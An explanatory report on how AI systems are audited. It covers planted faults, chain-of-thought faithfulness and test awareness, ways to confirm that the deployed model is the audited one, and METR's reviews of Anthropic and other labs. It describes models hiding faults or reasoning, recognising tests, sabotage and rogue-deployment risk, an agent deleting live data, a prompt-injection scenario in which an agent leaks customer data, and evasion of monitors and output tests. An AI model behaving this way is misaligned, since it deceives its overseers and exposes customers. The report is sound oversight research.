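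This audit needed no analysis of activations. Together with AuditBench, it suggests that a developer with limited time should first give auditors the transcripts, the written reasoning and flexible control over inputs. The results support Casper and colleagues' argument most clearly on training data. They provide little evidence on two other parts of the argument, gradients and further training, because the experiments were not designed to compare them.

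### Are planted faults like natural ones?

Researchers usually plant a fault by briefly training the model further on one subject, which can leave unusually clear traces. In the Marks experiment, the training data even contained documents that named the fault, and auditors of a real model can't expect to find such documents.

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, measured how much the method used to plant a quirk in a model matters. They used seven training methods to give each of 61 small models one of three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. They adjusted the training so that nearly all the models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. They then examined the models with four white-box tools, including activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about activations.

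The oracles led to a correct identification of the quirk 41.1% of the time on average across the directly trained models. The figure was 10.8% for models in which the researchers had blended the quirk into one stage of the original training, which is closer to how a natural fault might arise, and 16.3% for models that had learned the quirk from other models' answers. The tools generally worked better when auditors could compare the model with a version that lacked the quirk, but such a version often doesn't exist for a real model. All the models had only about a billion parameters, so the figures may not apply to large ones, but they show that success on one planted fault doesn't reliably predict success on another.

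In other ways, planted faults may be harder to find. The AuditBench models were trained not to admit their behaviour, whereas many natural faults, such as Claude answering in Russian, are obvious without an audit. Real auditors can also use complaints from users and months of logs.

Another weakness of most of these experiments is that every model in them has a fault, so they measure how often auditors find real faults but not how often they would report a fault in a sound model. The saboteur study did include benign models, and the researcher estimated the chance that each was a saboteur at up to 50%.

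### Does written reasoning give the real cause?

A chain of thought is faithful if it reflects what actually produced the answer. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* by asking models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably caused the change, and a faithful chain of thought would mention it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

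Later models show similar omissions. In the Transluce study, for example, their reasoning seldom mentioned the user identities that had shifted their answers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues instead looked for cases where Claude Opus 4.6 registered that it was taking a test but did not write this. They took 50 random fragments from each response and checked whether the natural language autoencoder described any of them as part of a test.

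By this measure, more than 5% of transcripts showed awareness of the test in 10 of 16 evaluations. In 7 of those 10, no transcript contained any written sign of it. The tool also flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions used for comparison, and both were conversations about designing tests. When the researchers rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to be more realistic, measured awareness fell or stayed the same in all of them.

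Nobody can directly observe what the model "believed", so these percentages are useful mainly for comparing one test with another. The tool also misses some cases. In a blackmail scenario, the model wrote that it might be in a test more often than the tool detected this suspicion. Auditors can still treat such a measurement as a warning that a good result on a behavioural test may not carry over to real use.

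Explanations that a model gives afterwards are even less reliable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues observe that a model answering a follow-up question can draw conclusions from the whole transcript that it had not drawn at the time. This is another reason to doubt the PocketOS agent's account of its guess about staging.

Written reasoning is therefore more useful for raising suspicion than for removing it. If a model states a plan to sabotage, auditors have a reason to investigate and can compare the plan with what the model did, but they learn much less from the absence of such a plan.

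### Using models that people can read

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, proposed avoiding the problem in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019). She argues that a simplified explanation of a complex model must be wrong somewhere, because an explanation that always matched the model would be equivalent to it. If a model helps decide who goes to prison, an explanation that matches 90% of its decisions is wrong about one person in ten.

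Rudin's main example is COMPAS, the program for predicting reoffending that ProPublica had examined. A list of three rules was about as accurate, predicting a new arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. A defendant can apply these rules by hand, find a mistake in the record, or object that age should not count. Rudin argues that the supposed trade-off between accuracy and interpretability usually does not exist when the data consist of meaningful categories like these.

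Nobody has written a short list of rules that can program a computer, hold a conversation or recognise a cyclist in the rain, so giving up complex models would mean giving up these abilities. The case for complex models is much weaker for decisions about bail or credit, where the inputs often fit in a small table and a simple model may do just as well.

Rudin's approach can still apply to part of an AI agent. A complex model can write the commands while a simple program decides which ones may run. A rule that holds every deletion of live data until a person approves it is short enough for an auditor to read in full, and it works the same way regardless of the model's reasoning. It would have stopped the deletion at PocketOS if every command had to pass through it. Such rules are less useful against subtly wrong code or misleading advice, because the harm can't be identified from any single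 command.

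## How can an auditor confirm that the audited system is the one in use?

Audit findings apply only to the system that the auditors examined, just as a rule that holds every deletion until a person approves it protects a company only while the rule is switched on. By the time somebody relies on the findings, customers may be using a different model, or the same model with different tools and permissions.

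### Errors from auditing the wrong unit

Brundage and colleagues use the term *abstraction error* for a wrong conclusion that comes from treating one part of a company's systems as representative of the whole. The finding about that part can still be correct. They describe four ways this happens.

Besides its public product, a developer usually runs research models for its own staff, previews for partners, versions adapted to particular customers, and internal tools with wider permissions. An auditor could find the best-known product well controlled and miss a riskier variant that the developer never offered for testing.

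The same model behaves differently in different configurations. Configuration drift occurs when a company changes the model's configuration after the audit, such as its hidden instructions, a filter, or the rules that decide which requests go to which model. Auditors can also examine the wrong configuration if they test a staging version without checking that it matches the live one.

A system can also be unsafe even when each part is safe on its own. A model that refuses a harmful request in one conversation may still help if a user spreads the project over several, or if other software links the model's answers into a long chain of actions. Conversely, a model with worrying abilities may pose little risk behind strong controls, so testing the model alone would overstate the risk.

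A company may protect its public interface with logins, usage limits and monitoring for abuse but guard the stored weights poorly. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without any of those protections. According to Brundage and colleagues, thieves have stolen AI research from at least two frontier developers.

### An agent that passes its audit and gains a tool

A car rental firm, for example, might have an AI agent that reads customers' emails, looks up bookings and drafts replies for staff to check and send. The audit criterion is that no customer's details leave the firm without staff approval. Attackers can hide instructions to an agent in ordinary text, known as prompt injection, so the auditors send the agent 300 emails with a hidden instruction to pass on the customer list. The agent follows the instruction six times (2%) and puts the list in its draft, but each time the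 reviewer notices and deletes the draft. The auditors correctly conclude that the criterion holds for this setup.

A month later, the firm gives the agent a tool that sends routine confirmations without review. The agent's weights, instructions and access to bookings stay the same. If it still obeys 2% of hidden instructions, an attacker who sends 100 emails containing them has an 87% chance (1 − 0.98<sup>100</sup>) of receiving the list at least once.

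Everything the auditors observed is still true of the model. The data stayed inside the firm because the agent had no tool for sending it out, and the audit report may not mention this, because people rarely list the tools that an agent lacks. To rely on the old report, the firm would have to confirm that both the model and everything around it are unchanged, but most technical checks address only the model.

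### Comparing outputs

Many companies sell access to models that run on their own servers, and customers see only the text the models return. A provider can save money by secretly substituting a smaller model or by quantizing the advertised one, which means storing its weights with less precision.

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compares two samples of answers. The auditor sends the same prompts to the service and to a trusted copy of the model, then tests whether both sets of answers could have come from the same source. The most effective measure in the paper's experiments counts the positions at which two answers have the same fragment of text.

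Suppose the trusted copy answers "the car is ready" and "the car is here", while the service answers "your car is ready" and "your car is here". The two answers in each group have the same word at three positions. The four pairs that take one answer from each group match at 3, 2, 2 and 3 positions, an average of 2.5. The distance between the groups is the similarity within one group plus the similarity within the other, minus twice the average similarity between them, or 3 + 3 − 2 × 2.5 = 1. If both groups came from the same model, the distance would average zero.

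The auditor tests whether chance could explain a distance by shuffling the answers between the groups many times and recalculating the distance each time. If no more than 5% of the shuffled distances are at least as large as the real one, the auditor concludes that the sources differ.

With an average of ten answers to each of 25 prompts, the test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting changes such as quantization. It detected nearly every swap between different models, but only about three-quarters of swaps between some members of the Llama family. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial services that offered Llama models in summer 2024, for less than $1 each. Eleven differed from the weights Meta published. A provider may have implemented a setting wrongly, so a difference does not prove deceit.

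A dishonest provider can make the test much weaker by mixing answers from a quantized model with answers from the original. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found that when 20% of answers came from the quantized model, the test raised an alarm about 5% of the time, the same rate as for an honest provider. For smaller models, it usually missed quantization even when every answer came from the quantized version. Ordinary benchmarks did not help much either, since Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% on a general-knowledge test and its quantized version scored 77.8%.

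A provider could also recognise likely audit questions and send only those to the advertised model. Auditors therefore need prompts that resemble ordinary traffic, sent from accounts the provider cannot link to them. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which applied the test to unofficial services offering models such as GPT-5, warns that passing does not prove a service runs the model it advertises. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) estimates what share of requests a service sends to a substitute model.

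An auditor can make a stronger comparison with extra information from the provider. Log probabilities show how likely the model was to choose each fragment, and small changes in the weights affect them. But 4 of the 11 providers that Cai and colleagues surveyed in March 2025 did not offer log probabilities, and the same model gives slightly different values on different hardware. The provider can also fix the seed, the starting value for the random numbers a model uses to choose each fragment. According to *DiFR* (2025), this makes the output almost predictable, so an auditor can check individual choices instead of comparing whole distributions.

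These tests need only prompts and answers, so they work on models of any size. They also require a trustworthy reference. If a model's weights are secret, the auditors can collect reference answers during the audit and later compare them with answers from the public service. A match would be evidence that the rental firm's agent still uses the same model, but it would not reveal the new email tool.

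### Hardware attestation

A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a processor that keeps its contents encrypted and closed to outsiders, including the operator of the machine. Attestation is a signed statement from the chip about what it has loaded there. It works in four steps:

1. The auditors calculate a hash of the software and weights that passed the audit.
2. They send the live server a random number, so that the operator can't reuse an old statement.
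3. The chip calculates a hash of what it has loaded and signs it, together with the random number, using a key that the manufacturer built in.
4. The auditors check the signature and compare the two hashes.

*Attestable Audits* (2025) extends this to the audit itself. Its prototype ran benchmarks on Llama 3.1 inside a protected environment. The design places signed results in a public registry, where users can check that the model answering them is the one that was tested.

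Attestation need not slow a system much. Cai and colleagues ran an 8-billion-parameter model on an Nvidia H100 and found that protection slowed text generation by 3% with 64 simultaneous requests and by 15% with a single request. Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, measured a slowdown of 4–8% on the same type of chip, and ran models of up to 70 billion parameters inside protected Intel processors. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, tested Nvidia's newer B200 chips and found a slowdown of about 1–3% with a well-configured system but 30–40% with standard software. Both authors work for Confidential.ai, a vendor in this field, so an independent repeat would be useful.

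The auditors now have to trust the chip maker instead of the operator's word about the software. Song (2026) points out in *FlashProve-Next* that this means trusting the maker's signing keys, its built-in software, and the chip's resistance to side-channel attacks, which extract secrets from signs such as timing or power use. Customers also need a connection that ends inside the protected environment. Otherwise, the operator could attest one server and answer them from another.

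The hash covers only what the chip measured. If the rental firm keeps its agent's tool list in a settings file outside the measured package, adding the email tool will not change the hash. Including the list and the permissions in the package solves this, but then every harmless edit also changes the hash, so the auditor can't tell from a mismatch alone whether the change matters.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

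A zero-knowledge proof lets a company show that it carried out a stated computation correctly without revealing the secret numbers it used. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes how a provider could commit to a model and then prove that each response came from it. The commitment is a short value, calculated from the weights, that the provider can't later match to different weights.

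Such proofs are possible because checking a computation can take much less work than doing it. Language models spend most of their effort multiplying large tables of numbers. Suppose a provider multiplies the table with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) by the table with rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), and claims that the result has rows (19, 22) and (43, 51). The last number should be 50. The verifier picks two random numbers, say 2 and 3, and uses them to combine the columns:

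| Step | First number | Second number |
|---|---|---|
| Combine the columns of the second table | 5 × 2 + 6 × 3 = 28 | 7 × 2 + 8 × 3 = 38 |
| Multiply the first table by these numbers | 1 × 28 + 2 × 38 = 104 | 3 × 28 + 4 × 38 = 236 |
| Combine the columns of the claimed result | 19 × 2 + 22 × 3 = 104 | 43 × 2 + 51 × 3 = 239 |

The last two rows should be identical, but 236 differs from 239, so the claim is false. Multiplying two tables with 5,000 rows and columns the ordinary way takes 125 billion multiplications, while this check takes 75 million. The verifier must choose the random numbers after the provider has fixed its answer, because a provider who knew them could design an error that cancels out.

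In this example the verifier sees every number, so nothing stays secret. Proof systems apply more elaborate checks to numbers that the provider has committed to, and a zero-knowledge system also masks the values that it reveals along the way. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, gives figures for several systems:

| System | Largest model | Proving cost | Hides the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | 13 billion parameters | Under 15 minutes per inference | Yes |
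| Sable (2026) | 32 billion | 41–50 times the original computation | No |
| FlashProve (2026), by Anthropic | 400.7 billion, of which each fragment uses 16.15 billion | 71–93 times the processing of the same text | Yes |

The FlashProve cost comes from Song and uses a different baseline from Sable's, so the two ratios are not directly comparable. Sable proves a request of 4,096 fragments in 92.5 seconds on one processor, for about 6.4 cents. Sable is meant for models with public weights, because about 19,000 of its proofs would reveal secret weights.

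These proofs depend on cryptographic assumptions and correct proof software, but not on the provider's honesty. They usually cover an integer version of the model rather than the original, because the proof systems need exact whole numbers, while ordinary inference uses decimals whose rounding varies with the hardware. The two versions can behave differently. Sable's integer version of a 32-billion-parameter model chose the same next fragment of text as the original at 86.3% of positions. FlashProve's version differed from the original at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. A proof about the integer version applies to the system in use only if the provider serves that version, in which case it is also the version auditors need to test.

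Auditors also need to check how much of a response the proof covers. By default, a FlashProve proof covers a single fragment, and it does not cover random sampling. Sable covers the whole response, including the random sampling and the rule for when to stop.

Checking a random selection of the computation takes less work than checking all of it. In Song's design, the provider keeps running its normal model and proves only some blocks of the work. If at least half the work is wrong, the chance that 105 randomly chosen blocks all pass is at most 1 in 2<sup>105</sup>. Even a provider that made 2<sup>64</sup> attempts to cheat would have only about a 1 in 2 trillion chance of success. But the default settings tolerate errors in just under half the work, so they could miss a provider that replaced 49% of the fragments in every reply, although they would catch one that replaced the whole model.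 Song's main demonstration used a model with only 0.6 billion parameters and took 450 seconds.

Other sampling methods have different trade-offs. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that recording a commitment to the computation takes 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for a full zkLLM proof on a 7-billion-parameter model, but the method assumes that different models have distinguishable internal values. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) reports a test on a 70-billion-parameter model, but only a single run.

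A proof of the model's response would not have protected the rental firm, because the committed model itself could have generated the command to email the customer list. *zkAgent* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) extends proofs to tool calls, which would prevent a provider from inventing a tool's results, but somebody would still have to decide whether the agent should have the tool.

### Models that nobody mentioned

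Output tests, attestation and proofs all start with a system that the auditors know about, so they can't reveal a secret variant. An employee could also carry weights out of a data centre on a USB stick. Brundage and colleagues suggest compute accounting, in which auditors compare the computing power a company used with the work it has disclosed. If training, testing and customer requests account for 90% of the total, the auditors can ask about the other 10%. The unexplained part limits how large a hidden training run could have been, but small changes such as switching off a safety filter use almost no computing power. Protected channels and rewards for whistleblowers may work better for detecting those changes.

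Proofs of training could make such accounts harder to falsify. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) tested such a system on models of up to 13 billion parameters, where proving the operations it covers took 130.6 seconds for 512 fragments of text. A frontier training run involves trillions of fragments, so auditors would need far more efficient proofs or very selective sampling.

### Protecting secrets during an inspection

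To identify the audited system, auditors may need to see weights, source code, security plans or customers' data. Any copy they take away could be stolen. Brundage and colleagues propose several ways to reduce this risk, some borrowed from company takeovers, where buyers routinely inspect a competitor's secrets.

On-site reading rooms keep documents on the company's premises or on devices it supplies and monitors. This is simple and possible now, but a company that monitors the devices can see which documents interest the auditors. It could then prepare its answers or adjust its systems before a test.

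Restricted teams limit who sees the most sensitive material. In a takeover, a "clean team" reads confidential files but takes no part in decisions where that information would create a conflict of interest. Similarly, an AI audit could let two vetted specialists read the security plans and share only their conclusions with colleagues. Dividing the material among several teams reduces the damage from a leak but makes it easier to miss a risk that depends on facts from two teams. The lead auditor therefore needs enough access to connect their findings.

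Secure computing environments let auditors test a model without taking it away, and they hide the test questions from the developer. They can use the same protected hardware as attestation. OpenMined, an organisation that develops privacy software, has tried this with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute on protected H100 chips, though only with small models that were not in production. Both sides need to inspect the software inside the environment beforehand, since a hidden flaw could leak the weights or the questions.

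Automated summaries are the least demanding option for the company. A language model reads the confidential documents and gives the auditors a version without the sensitive details. It may also leave out important details, by mistake or because the company chose its instructions. Auditors could estimate how often this happens by having a restricted team compare a random sample of summaries with the originals. If the team checks 60 and finds no serious omissions, the rate of such omissions is probably below 5%.

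When a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to count the missing evidence against it.

### Monitoring and expiry

Different parts of a company change at different speeds, so reviewing them all at the same interval would waste effort on some and miss changes in others. Brundage and colleagues recommend a thorough review once or twice a year for slow-moving matters such as safety culture and incident handling. A new release, a major training run or a serious incident should trigger its own review. Automated tools should continuously monitor settings and public behaviour.

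For the rental firm, the audit report could list its conditions like this:

| Condition | Check | If it changes |
|---|---|---|
| The model version is the same | Attestation at every restart, or regular output tests | Repeat the 300 test emails |
| The agent can only read emails, look up bookings and write drafts | Automatic check of tools and permissions every hour | Suspend the conclusion until auditors test the new setup |
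| Staff review every draft | Monthly comparison of drafts with the log of approvals | Investigate, and suspend the conclusion if drafts went out unread |
| A named manager approves changes to the agent | Yearly interviews and a review of records | Reassess how far to rely on the firm's own reports |

With this list, adding the email tool would suspend the audit's conclusion within an hour. The firm would do better to announce the tool in advance, so that the auditors could rerun their test of 300 emails in a harmless copy of the environment and find the leak before any customer's data was at risk. They would not have to repeat the rest of the audit.

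Deciding which changes matter is the hardest part. Financial auditors have thresholds for how large an error must be before it affects their opinion, but Brundage and colleagues note that there is no equivalent consensus for AI systems. A new tool or permission is easy to classify because it adds something the agent can do. The effect of rewording the agent's instructions is much harder to predict, so a short automatic retest is more sensible than ignoring the edit or cancelling the report.

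Frequent testing also produces false alarms. An output test with a 5% false-alarm rate, run once a day, would wrongly report a change about 18 times a year. Auditors can require stronger evidence for an alarm, but then they need more answers per test to detect real changes. A reasonable compromise is to repeat the test with a larger sample after an alarm.

Monitoring needs a channel that carries information out of the company without giving attackers a way in. A data diode, a device that lets information flow in only one direction, could send the auditors a few agreed facts, such as the hash of the running model. Auditors could also work permanently inside the company, as American regulators do at nuclear power plants and the largest banks. An inspector with access to the rental firm's planning meetings would probably have heard about the email tool before anyone switched it on.

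## How have outside reviews of AI companies worked in practice?

Until autumn 2026, outside reviewers of AI companies mostly worked from the documents and test access that developers agreed to give them. The fullest public record of these reviews comes from METR, the nonprofit that measures models' time horizons, because METR usually describes what a company let it see and what it had to leave out.

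METR tested GPT-4 and Claude in early 2023, but it explained in *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* that this work should not be considered an audit. Non-disclosure agreements covered all of it, METR had no right to share its findings with outsiders, and there was no formal expectation that the results would influence release decisions. By September 2026, METR had listed 15 evaluation reports, 12 of them in partnership with developers. Since October 2025, it has also reviewed developers' own arguments about risk and, more recently, the companies themselves.

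### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which can be used to judge these reviews. An auditor at each level also gets all the access listed in the rows for lower levels.

| Level | Duration | Access | Methods | Readiness in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions of a model, with its chain of thought and with safety filters on or off; written statements from the company; a little non-public information | Private tests for dangerous abilities; limited red-teaming; document review; interviews with key staff | Feasible, with early pilots done |
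| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access to key systems; samples of training data and logs; records of computing power, decisions and incidents; full safety arguments | Repeating some of the company's tests; looking for models that underperform on purpose; checking that tested models match those in use; interviews across departments | Expected by early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years for the lead auditor | White-box access to all models; detailed logs and accounts of computing power | Extensive continuous monitoring; authority to examine any area of concern | Not yet feasible |
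| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | A full understanding of the company's systems, hardware and governance | Verification designed to detect active deception | Not yet feasible |

The levels differ most in how far the auditor has to trust the company. Auditors at AAL-1 and AAL-2 can catch honest mistakes but would probably miss deliberate deception. Only auditors at AAL-4 could rule out deception on a scale that matters. Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 the highest level anyone had achieved by January 2026. They recommended it as a baseline for frontier developers, with AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones. Three of the paper's authors work at METR, so the scale is not entirely independent of the cases below.

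### Reviews of Anthropic's own risk reports

In 2025 Anthropic wrote a report arguing that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed very little risk of sabotage, meaning misaligned actions that a model takes on its own initiative and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. The report considered nine ways this could happen, such as planting hidden flaws in code or poisoning the training data of later models. Its argument depended mainly on three claims: Opus 4 was unreliable at long, complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning during them, and was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted across conversations.

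Anthropic asked METR to check the argument in its pilot sabotage risk report. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the company supplied the unredacted report, a critique by one of its own teams, sample data from its alignment tests, and answers from staff in writing and in interviews. METR also sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions that its judgement would depend on and asked the company to confirm them. In a follow-up question, METR asked whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report. METR published the checklist but could not publish Anthropic's responses.

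Both documents changed during the review. An earlier version of METR's text listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues. The final version listed 9 minor and 3 significant ones, partly because Anthropic had fixed some of the problems. One remaining significant issue was that the model might pursue a bad goal without ever writing about it in its chain of thought. METR still agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was very low.

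Anthropic also asked METR to comment publicly on the redactions. METR judged their scope, the reasons given for them, the balance between secrecy and public interest, and whether they affected any of its disagreements with the report. The redactions were small, and all were marked in the text. The only ones that mattered to METR's assessment concerned how much more capable Opus 4 was than an earlier model, and how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. Anthropic took METR's advice to describe this evidence in general terms in the public version.

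This review fits AAL-1 best. The full safety argument would fit AAL-2, but METR relied on documents, staff answers and tests it had done earlier for other purposes. METR acknowledged that a developer could have gamed the review.

METR used a better procedure for Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026. Anthropic shared an unredacted sabotage report dated 11 February and a revised version on 3 March, and METR published a review of each. METR recommends the first review because that one describes Anthropic's case before an outsider had helped improve it.

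In that first review, METR objected mainly that the model might have recognised Anthropic's alignment tests as tests. METR also noted some minor misbehaviour that the tests had missed. It agreed with Anthropic that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but said it was confident partly because the public had already been using the model for weeks without a major incident.

The same kind of later evidence decided the outcome of METR's May 2026 review of a section on automated research and development (R&D) in Anthropic's February risk report. Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating R&D in any field. METR found that the section did not adequately support this conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey about using the model. METR objected to the survey's small sample, coarse answer options and question framing, and noticed that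 Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". Anthropic also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion about the model, but wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had only had Anthropic's evidence. It agreed because its own tests since the release supported the conclusion, and because there were no public reports of the model automating any key field. Reporting only that METR agreed would leave out its more important finding about Anthropic's reasoning. Weeks of safe public use are good evidence about a model, but that evidence isn't available when a company is deciding whether to release it.

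The February report also drew on internal test suites and monitoring that Anthropic did not publish. METR had seen some of this material through other work, but its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* states that METR did not assess whether leaving it out was appropriate. The two 2026 reviews also belong at AAL-1, since METR was again mainly checking a case the company had built.

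### A pilot with four companies

Between 16 February and 16 March 2026, METR assessed whether the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission.

For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought. Each also shared non-public information about how staff used and monitored AI and how fast the AI was improving. METR sorted the evidence under means, motive and opportunity. It concluded that the companies' AI agents plausibly had all three to start a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one that would be very hard to stop. METR expected this to change substantially within months.

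METR first wrote a private report for each company, and the company then decided which of its non-public information could appear in the public report. A week before publication, METR sent all four companies a draft of the public report to notify them, not to seek their approval, and made minor edits in response. This gave METR more independence than some earlier agreements, which had required it to submit evaluation reports for approval.

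The terms also allowed any company to leave silently, for any reason, before it had approved the use of its information. If six companies had joined and the two with the worst findings had left, the published report would have named the same four participants without mentioning the other two. There is no sign that this happened, but readers cannot rule it out.

METR was unusually frank about how its relationships with the companies, which it depends on for access, affected its work. Those relationships were one reason it offered the silent exit, and they made it slower to contest redactions. It noted only the redactions it considered highly relevant to its conclusions, so it did not mark every interesting supporting detail that companies removed. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between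 companies.

METR stands by its conclusions. Nearly all these pressures would have made the report kinder to the companies, so the criticisms it published are more informative than the absence of others. The one-month window and the reliance on information from the companies put the pilot at AAL-1, although its subject, the internal use of AI across a whole company, is closer to AAL-2.

Outsiders have also tested individual safeguards inside companies. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) links to a report on a three-week exercise at OpenAI. During the exercise, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found vulnerabilities in the system that monitors the company's internal agents. OpenAI says it has patched the ones that affected live systems, but METR has not verified this.

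### How fast is Anthropic's research accelerating?

METR's deepest published review so far examined how much AI speeds up research before it can do all of the research itself, a question METR had criticised Anthropic for overlooking. According to Bot Mutiny, the METR team spent just over eleven weeks at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October, and did the work of roughly two and a half full-time employees. The team held around 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR as also listing test scores for internal models and forecasts for a future one.

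METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was very uncertain and would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

The main public evidence is an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. On this index, Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR said this gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. METR guessed that AI had caused about 80% of the acceleration.

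Access to private documents also let METR compare Anthropic's public statements with its internal ones. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below 2, and although Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

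The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy has an early warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. The public sentence was defensible as written, and no outsider could have seen the problem in it.

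METR could not complete everything it had planned. Midway through the review, Anthropic dropped a check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. Bot Mutiny reports that METR had not yet reached a conclusion on this. METR also disclosed that one team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

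This assessment comes closer to AAL-2 than METR's other published reviews because it lasted months and combined interviews with extensive internal records. But it covered one question, not the company's safety practices as a whole, and the AAL-2 list includes records of how a company allocates computing power.

### Evaluators inside the company

While that work was under way, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed making such access permanent. His essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, set out three steps for slowing AI development. Every frontier developer would admit outside evaluators permanently, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards, and democratic governments would then seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* that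 Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. It promised evaluators the same access as its own risk-assessment teams and the right to publish without its editorial control.

Amodei's reason was that a company's own reports are limited, however long they are. Anthropic's reports run to hundreds of pages, but "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). Embedded evaluators would check whether the company follows its safety practices, report incidents, and examine both the finished models and how the company trains them.

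Much of this depends on access to people. A document can show that a safety team approved a release, but staff may know that the team had one day to decide, or that a manager had already announced the release date. Brundage and colleagues want interviews to learn how decisions are made in practice and how far to trust the paperwork. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) lists speaking directly to employees among the advantages of embedded evaluation. With such access, METR could have asked the same staff better questions in May instead of only criticising Anthropic's survey. However, employees may be careful about what they tell an interviewer whose findings their employer will read.

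The first embedded evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, was announced on 18 September. On 15 October Anthropic reported in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that METR staff had started to receive "employee-like access". By then Anthropic had also signed a White House accord that included a pledge to work with outside auditors or evaluators. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees now have desks and company equipment in Anthropic's offices.

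An arrangement like this could approach AAL-3, which requires several years of involvement, if it lasts. But AAL-3 auditors must also have the authority to examine any area of concern, and METR lacked that authority, as Anthropic's decision to drop the check on computing power shows.

### Can an embedded evaluator stay independent?

Evaluators who share an office with the people they assess may come to share their assumptions, or hesitate to embarrass them. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR is too close to Anthropic socially, it has too few staff, and Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it grants. On the first point, Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant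 with comparable ties to a client would probably have to step aside.

To address this kind of concern, METR has a conflict of interest policy and publishes the conflicts it cannot remove. It is funded by donations and takes no payment for its assessments, although companies give it free use of their models. METR found Anthropic's argument inadequate in May and questioned the company's public wording in November, so closeness to the company has not prevented unwelcome findings. But in the pilot METR admitted that relationships had influenced what it left out, and outsiders can't tell how much it left out for that reason.

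The objection about staff is partly about numbers, and Anthropic is adding evaluators. Another evaluator is SecureBio, which created the virology test used on OpenAI's o3. But having more evaluators does not necessarily mean more independence. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, points out that Accenture, which Anthropic pays for its evaluation work, is also the largest corporate user of Anthropic's coding agent.

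Anthropic has proposed stricter rules for the industry. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes a framework that would require large developers to hire an evaluator with no financial ties to them. Accenture would probably not meet that requirement. The framework would also use a rating and assignment system to stop companies from choosing a lenient evaluator.

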